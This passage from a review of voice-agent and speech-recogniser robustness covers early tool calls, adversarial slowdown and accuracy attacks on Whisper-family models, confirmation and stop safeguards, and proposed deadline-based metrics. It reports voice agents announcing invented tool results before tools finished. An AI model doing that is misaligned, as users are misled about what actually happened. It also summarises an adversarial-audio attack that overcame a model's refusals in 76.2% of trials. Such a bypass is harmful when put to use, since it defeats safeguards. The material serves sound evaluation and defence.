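In one recording, the user asked for a flight to Rome and then changed the destination to Milan. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished, so it searched for Rome. The agent that used Whisper called its first tool 1.79 seconds after the user finished and still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Whisper finalising the original request before the correction arrived. Waiting to act therefore doesn't help if an earlier component has already discarded the rest of the sentence.

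Of the five agents with a reported rate of early tool calls, Grok had the highest rate and handled corrections worst. This is thin evidence for a general pattern, however. The self-correction scores are all multiples of 1/17, so they seem to come from only 17 recordings, although the paper describes 21 such requests. The best and worst agents on self-corrections differ by seven recordings. The agents also differ in many ways besides when they call tools.

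Voice agents can also carry out a command without replying. Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in response to 22 of the 100 requests, but it had called tools in 86% of those cases. A customer who heard no reply to "send the payment" might reasonably repeat the command, even though it had already worked.

He and colleagues tested how newer agents handle requests that change during a task. They gave each agent five requests with simulated tools that took 5 to 60 seconds, then withdrew one request while the tools were running. Four agents left the withdrawn result out of their report in 85 to 95% of the 20 cases, but GPT Live 1.0 did so in only 40%. These figures don't show whether the tool stopped. Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished, so a spoken "done" is also weak evidence that an action took place.

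None of these benchmarks delayed the recogniser to see how task success changed. Ray and colleagues used patient simulated customers, and the tools in both their test and Lin and colleagues' responded instantly. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that real services add timeouts and partial failures, which simulated tools don't fully reproduce. The benchmarks therefore measure how slow the agents are, but not how many tasks fail because of it.

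They also contain no adversarial perturbations, and Gao and colleagues ran their joint attack on recognisers with no agent attached. The closest test of a whole conversational system is Shamsaie and Modarressi's white-box attack on a model that listens and speaks at once. They forced the model to give chosen replies or stay silent, and they overcame its refusals in 76.2% of trials by placing an adversarial sound before harmful spoken requests. They didn't try to delay the model, and they judged its replies rather than any tool calls. The likely effect of a joint attack on an agent's actions can still only be inferred from separate experiments.

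### Safeguards and their costs

An agent can ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. *Voice Agents* describes how Yuma Voice AI's agents get spoken confirmation before changes such as cancellations and refunds. The account comes from the company, and *Voice Agents* cites no independent evaluation of whether the agents authorise these actions correctly. The agent has to include what the tool will do in its question so that the user can notice if a condition is missing from the transcript. For example, "Shall I cancel the transfer even if it has cleared?" is more useful than "Shall I go ahead?"

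Asking the user to confirm aloud adds about five seconds, with three seconds for the question, half a second for the answer and 1.4 seconds to process that answer. In the timeline above, the agent would receive permission at about 9.1 seconds, three seconds after the transfer had cleared. The spoken answer goes through the same recogniser, so an attacker who can alter all the audio could also corrupt the "no". A button on the user's phone avoids that risk, but it won't help someone who is driving or calling from a landline.

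Acting early is much safer when the agent can undo the action or when the action changes nothing. Jung and colleagues allow only searches to start early. In their 24 test requests with corrections, withdrawals or changes of topic, the assistant launched 21 early searches and used none of the results. The wasted searches used network traffic but didn't change anyone's calendar or alarms. A search can still reveal to an outside company something the user was about to take back. Holding a transfer is a compromise between searching and cancelling because the agent can release it later, but if nobody does, a bill could be paid late.

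A stop command should have its own route that doesn't wait for a full transcript. Braun's agent can pause without one because the pause responds to the sound of speech alone. A small detector trained only to recognise "stop" could be more selective. If it did a fixed amount of computation for each piece of audio, suppressing an end token could not slow it down, although an accuracy attack might still make it miss the word.

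A more sensitive stop channel produces more false alarms. Agents already often fail to ignore coughs, acknowledgements and remarks meant for someone else. In the test by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's agent handled only 6% of such sounds correctly, and the other two agents handled just over half correctly. Pausing and then resuming speech is a tolerable response to a false alarm, but abandoning a half-finished booking may not be. The stop signal also has to reach the software that runs the tools, because stopping the agent's speech does not recall a payment request that the bank has already accepted.

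Finally, the agent needs a time limit and a safe default for when it expires. The slowest final transcript in the tests by Qiu and colleagues took 601 milliseconds, so a one-second limit would have allowed all of them and caught a four-second delay. The limit would expire more often on poor mobile connections. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a request to send money. For a request to stop something, the agent should pause the activity and ask, because doing nothing lets it continue. An operator has to choose a default for each tool, and for some, such as one that calls an ambulance, acting by mistake and failing to act can both cause harm.

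## How to measure robustness when computation counts

A voice agent with a time limit needs a recogniser that gets the words right within that limit, even when someone has tampered with the audio. Of two widely used benchmarks, one measures accuracy under attack and the other measures speed on ordinary speech, but neither measures speed under attack. Attack papers do measure it, but they use different models, caps and units, so their results are hard to compare.

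### What current benchmarks report

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests recognisers on 114 kinds of altered speech, including noise, echo, special effects and two white-box accuracy attacks. One attack uses PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each recording, and the other computes a single perturbation meant to work on many. All the scores derive from WER. The main score for attacks is *WER degradation*, the WER on attacked speech minus the WER on clean speech. Under the per-recording attack, WER rose by 31 points for a large wav2vec 2.0 model, 54 for Whisper-large and 62 for NVIDIA's Canary.

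These scores sometimes contain signs of runaway text, which the benchmark doesn't report as extra computation. On accented Spanish, with no attacker involved, Canary's WER was about 208%, so it must have inserted more than one extra word for every word spoken. The per-recording attack raised Whisper-base's WER on Spanish to about 174%. Both models must have done extra decoding work, but WER doesn't measure how long it took.

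*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 recognisers by March 2026. The ranking lists each open model's WER and its *inverse real-time factor* (RTFx), the total length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it. Whisper-large-v3 has an RTFx of 146, meaning it transcribes 146 seconds of audio per second. The ranking lists no RTFx for commercial services.

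RTFx measures how much audio a machine can process, not how long a person waits. Srivastav and colleagues processed up to 64 recordings at a time on one data-centre graphics processor. At an RTFx of 146, a batch of 64 ten-second recordings takes 4.4 seconds. That is 0.07 seconds of machine time per recording, but if the results come back together, everyone waits 4.4 seconds. *MDM-ASR* (2026), which proposes a faster decoding method, also averages RTFx over ordinary test recordings, with a cap of 256 tokens, which is ample for normal speech.

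Comparing two models shows what each benchmark leaves out. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B and Whisper-large-v3 have almost the same average WER on the leaderboard, 7.40% and 7.44%, but Parakeet is 19 times as fast. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, the per-recording attack raised Parakeet's WER by 71 points, compared with 54 for an earlier version of Whisper-large. However, an attacker can slow Whisper by making its decoder run on, whereas Parakeet's CTC decoder can't take extra steps. Which model is more robust therefore depends on how much the operator minds delay.

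### How the ranking changes

Under the joint attack, the choice of measure matters even within one family of models. The table ranks the five Whisper sizes from least to most affected, using Gao and colleagues' white-box results on LibriSpeech at 35 dB.

| Attack and measure | Least affected | | | | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, WER | Large, 33% | Medium, 65% | Small, 75% | Base, 89% | Tiny, 93% |
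| PGD, tokens | Large, 22 | Medium, 27 | Small, 28 | Base, 32 | Tiny, 35 |
| Joint, WER | Large, 54% | Medium, 64% | Small, 74% | Base, 88% | Tiny, 91% |
| Joint, tokens | Small, 214 | Medium, 234 | Tiny, 296 | Base, 300 | Large, 301 |

Whisper-large appears to be the most robust on both measures when models are tested only with the standard accuracy attack. Under the joint attack, it still has the lowest WER but produces the longest output.

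Whisper-large's last place is a near tie and doesn't hold in every test. It came third for length at 30 dB and on LJ-Speech at 35 dB. It is safer to conclude that its advantage in accuracy doesn't carry over to length. In three of the four tests its transcripts were longer than those of both Whisper-small and Whisper-medium, and in the fourth it tied with Whisper-medium. Token counts also understate the larger models' computation, because each token passes through more layers.

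### Choosing a measure of cost

No single measure of cost covers everything an attack can do.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Decoder steps, which largely determine the delay on a given machine | Encoder work, slower steps in larger models, discarded attempts |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic, whatever the machine | Time spent fetching weights or waiting for the previous token |
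| Latency | How long the user waits | How the result would change with other hardware, software or traffic |
| Energy | Electricity use and battery drain | Whether anyone had to wait |
| Peak memory | Whether a request fits on the machine | How long the request occupies that memory |
| Price | What the customer pays | Costs that the provider absorbs |

*AESOP* uses FLOPs as its main measure because the count doesn't depend on the device. For Whisper, FLOPs would make the joint attack look almost harmless, since in the recount above they rose by about 20% for Whisper-large while the estimated delay rose roughly elevenfold. The number of tokens is a better device-independent measure, provided that it covers every decoder step, including those in attempts that Whisper's software discards.

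*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes the same problem in image recognition. Some researchers count the final boxes that an object detector reports, although the delay depends on how many candidate boxes it had to sort through. The survey recommends reporting both the measured time and a count of the work that determines the delay.

An attack can increase energy use far more than it increases running time. When Li and colleagues attacked a wildlife-monitoring chain, the time per image rose from 21 milliseconds to 8.8 seconds, a factor of 419, while the energy rose from 0.04 to 1,720 joules, a factor of 43,000. Average power therefore rose from about 2 watts to about 195, presumably because the attack kept a mostly idle processor busy. The chain used untrained models, so the size of these increases is not typical, but an attack could clearly drain a device's battery more than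 the slower response suggests.

Peak memory rose only modestly in *Never Stop Speaking*, and it also varies without an attack. On the smaller model, recordings with random noise needed 8.6 GB and clean ones 8.9 GB, a difference about a sixth as large as the attack's effect. Multiplying the memory a request uses by how long the request holds it would better measure the effect on other users.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list higher service fees among the harms of such attacks, but who pays for the extra computation depends on the contract. A customer charged per token would pay those higher fees, but if the customer is charged per minute of audio, the provider would bear the cost.

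Slowdown factors need to be reported with absolute times. In the *SlothSpeech* tests, Speech2Text's 40-fold and 9-fold slowdowns both brought its running time to nearly 9 seconds, and the factors differed only because the starting times did. For an altered recording, the natural baseline is the same recording without the perturbation.

### Rare long delays

Most of these papers report averages, which don't distinguish a small delay for everyone from a long delay for a few. With 500 recordings, for example, an average of 43 tokens could come from 500 transcripts of that length, or from 476 normal transcripts of 23 tokens and 24 looping ones of 440. By the earlier timing estimate, everyone would wait about 0.6 seconds at most in the first case, while 24 people would wait nearly 6 seconds in the second.

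High percentiles of latency can reveal slowdowns that affect only a few requests. The 95th percentile (P95) is the time within which 95% of requests finish. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 requests take 0.4 seconds and 20 take 4 seconds. The mean is 0.47 seconds and the median and P95 are 0.4, so all three look normal, but P99 is 4 seconds. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* recommends reporting the median, P95 and P99, with and without an attack.

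P99 also misses long delays if they affect fewer than 1% of requests, and it is unreliable in small tests because, with 500 recordings, it depends on the five slowest. Even if none of the 500 causes a long delay, the true rate of long delays could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Timing the same recording repeatedly doesn't help, because it measures how much the machine's speed varies, not how often the attack works.

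### Error at a deadline

Percentiles still leave accuracy and delay as separate results. One way to combine them is to count words that don't arrive in time as missing. Choose a limit D, measured from the end of the speech, and score whatever text the system has made available by then:

E(D) = WER( text available at time D, correct text )

With no limit, this becomes the ordinary WER. The measure is illustrative and is not an established standard for speech. Computer vision has a precedent in *streaming perception*, which evaluates a system on live video by the output it has ready at each moment, so a slow detector scores lower if the scene has already changed. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* explains why delay matters with the example of an autonomous vehicle that detects a pedestrian one second late and may have no time to act.

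The doubling loss is a good test case. Used alone on what was almost certainly Whisper-tiny, it raised WER only from 5% to 7% but increased the average transcript length from 19 to 270 tokens. At the earlier timing estimate of 75 milliseconds plus 13 per token, a 270-token transcript takes 3.6 seconds. After one second, the decoder has written about 71 tokens, of which the first 19 or so contain the sentence and the other 52 are surplus.

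| Attack and system | Text available after one second | E(1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, either system | Whole sentence | 5% |
| Doubling, waits for the final text | None | 100% |
| Doubling, uses text as it arrives and removes the surplus | Whole sentence | 7% |
| Doubling, uses text as it arrives and keeps everything | Sentence and 52 surplus tokens | About 290% |
| Joint attack, waits for the final text | None | 100% |
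| Joint attack, uses text as it arrives and removes the surplus | Mostly wrong words | 91% |

(The 290% treats each token as a word, so it is approximate.)

For a system that waits for the final text, the speed-only attack does as much damage with a WER of 7% as the joint attack does with a WER of 91%. The joint attack's extra wrong words matter only to a system that can use the start of the transcript before the rest is finished.

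The table assumes that every transcript has the average length, which is unlikely. If loops ran to 350 tokens and the remaining transcripts kept their normal length, about 76% of recordings would loop. A system that waits would lose those recordings completely and get the others nearly right, so its overall error would be about 78%.

The result also depends on the machine, because the same attack could be harmless on one computer and make every transcript late on another. A system that took less than 3.4 milliseconds per token would finish all 270 tokens within the second, and its error would fall back to 7% once it removed the surplus tokens. Whisper-tiny has few layers, so it might be that fast on good hardware.

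A simple formula in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* gives the point at which a slowdown starts to matter. If a system normally takes T seconds and one stage accounts for a fraction f of that time, an attack that slows this stage by a factor A misses the deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a voice agent normally replies in 1.5 seconds, must reply within 2.75 seconds, and spends 0.29 seconds writing a 22-token transcript. Then f is 0.19, and the reply is late once the transcript grows about 5.4-fold, to roughly 118 tokens. The original *SlothSpeech* attack on Whisper stays well below that threshold on average, while the joint attack exceeds it for all five model sizes.

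### What to report

Measurement starts with two WERs, one for the whole transcript and one for the part that Gao and colleagues score, which is cut to the length of the correct text. In the doubling test, the first would be over 1,300% and the second is 7%. A reader needs both to know that the system transcribed the sentence mostly correctly and then went into a loop. Separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions would also distinguish a loop from a muted recording.

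An evaluation should list error and computation together for each recording, because separate averages don't show whether an attack increases both on the same recording. Suppose an attack produces an average WER of 50% and an average transcript length of 160 tokens. Half the transcripts could be completely wrong and 300 tokens long, while the other half are correct and 20 tokens long. The same averages would result if the wrong transcripts were 20 tokens long and the correct ones 300, but then the attack would never make recognition both wrong and slow on the same recording.

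The same principle applies when researchers try several attacks. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) counts a recording as safe only if the model gets it right under all four attacks tested. If two attacks each defeat a different 30 of 100 recordings, accuracy is 70% under either attack, but only 40% of recordings are safe under both. The paper tests tasks such as recognising keywords and identifying speakers. For transcription, a recording could count as safe if its text is accurate enough and arrives in time under every attack.

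Results at one noise level aren't enough, because error and output length don't always rise together, as the joint attack showed. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) prepares noise at four levels, from 20 down to 0 dB, but reports only the 10 dB results. Reports of speech robustness tests should plot both error and computation across all the noise levels.

Decoder settings, especially the length cap, can determine how large an attack's effect is. High caps are common outside speech recognition too. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their typical output. A report should therefore state the cap, the rules for retries and how the decoder picks tokens. It should also give the number of transcripts the software cut short or refused, since a limit can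 replace a delay with missing text.

Numerical precision belongs on that list too. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports that changing the number format a recogniser calculates with, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit, consistently weakened two accuracy attacks. If efficiency attacks are equally sensitive, two laboratories using different precisions could get different results from the same model and file.

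The hardware description should cover the processor, the serving software, the number of requests processed together and how busy the machine was. Load can matter more than the attack itself. In one case that *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites, an attack roughly doubled the demand on a cloud service that was already near capacity. The P99 latency of other users' requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived. Tests of shared services should measure other users' waits as well as the attacker's.

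The attacker's budget includes access to the model, the number of optimisation steps, restarts and computing time. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports an attack that takes 50 steps and about 10 seconds per recording on one graphics processor. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) divides the time spent making an attack by the length of the audio. For a reusable perturbation, it spreads the training time over all the test recordings.

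An attack can look fast or slow depending on how many recordings its training time is divided among. Training a muting segment took 0.6 to 10 seconds per recording when averaged over the 2,939 test recordings, but it would take 3 to 51 minutes per recording for an attacker who needed only ten. It is clearer to report the one-time training time and the time for each further use separately, and to include failed attempts.

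Anyone who tests a defence should let the attacker adapt to it. Two of the four attacks in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* take the defence into account, and all four run for 50 steps with two restarts. Tests of repetition detectors and of Whisper's retry rule should include attackers who know about them.

### Objections

Delays measured on one machine may be a poor guide to delays on another. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a re-examination of attacks on object detectors, which found that the attacks couldn't exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds on graphics processors, though one detector reached two seconds on ordinary processors. This is a good reason not to compare raw times from different papers, but leaving out time altogether would ignore the harm that delay causes. If researchers publish the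 number of decoder steps and the time per step, others can substitute their own machine's time per step, as in the 3.4-millisecond calculation above.

The protocol is also slow to run. At 10 seconds per recording, attacking 500 recordings takes about 1.4 hours. Five model sizes, four loudness levels and two attacks make 40 such runs, or about 56 hours on one graphics processor, not counting any adapted attacks. Ready-made files would save only some of this time because, as Shah and colleagues point out, researchers have to compute these attacks separately for each model. A faster version could use all 500 recordings at one loudness level and 100 at each of the others. The smaller sets would show the general trend but could miss delays that affect 1 or 2% of recordings.

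Any single deadline is arbitrary, since one suited to live captions is wrong for a recorded lecture. Plotting E(D) over a range of deadlines avoids choosing one and lets operators read off the error for their own. In the doubling example, a system that waits for the final text and then removes the loop has an error of 100% for deadlines under 3.6 seconds and 7% for longer ones. With a sharp cutoff, a transcript that is 10 milliseconds late counts the same as one that never arrives, so the results should also include how late the late transcripts were.

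E(D) gives a missing word and a wrong word the same weight. But an agent that receives no text can ask again, whereas it may act on text that is wrong. The measure is useful for comparing recognisers with the same job and limit, but operators still need separate counts of missing and wrong words to judge which failures their software can handle safely.
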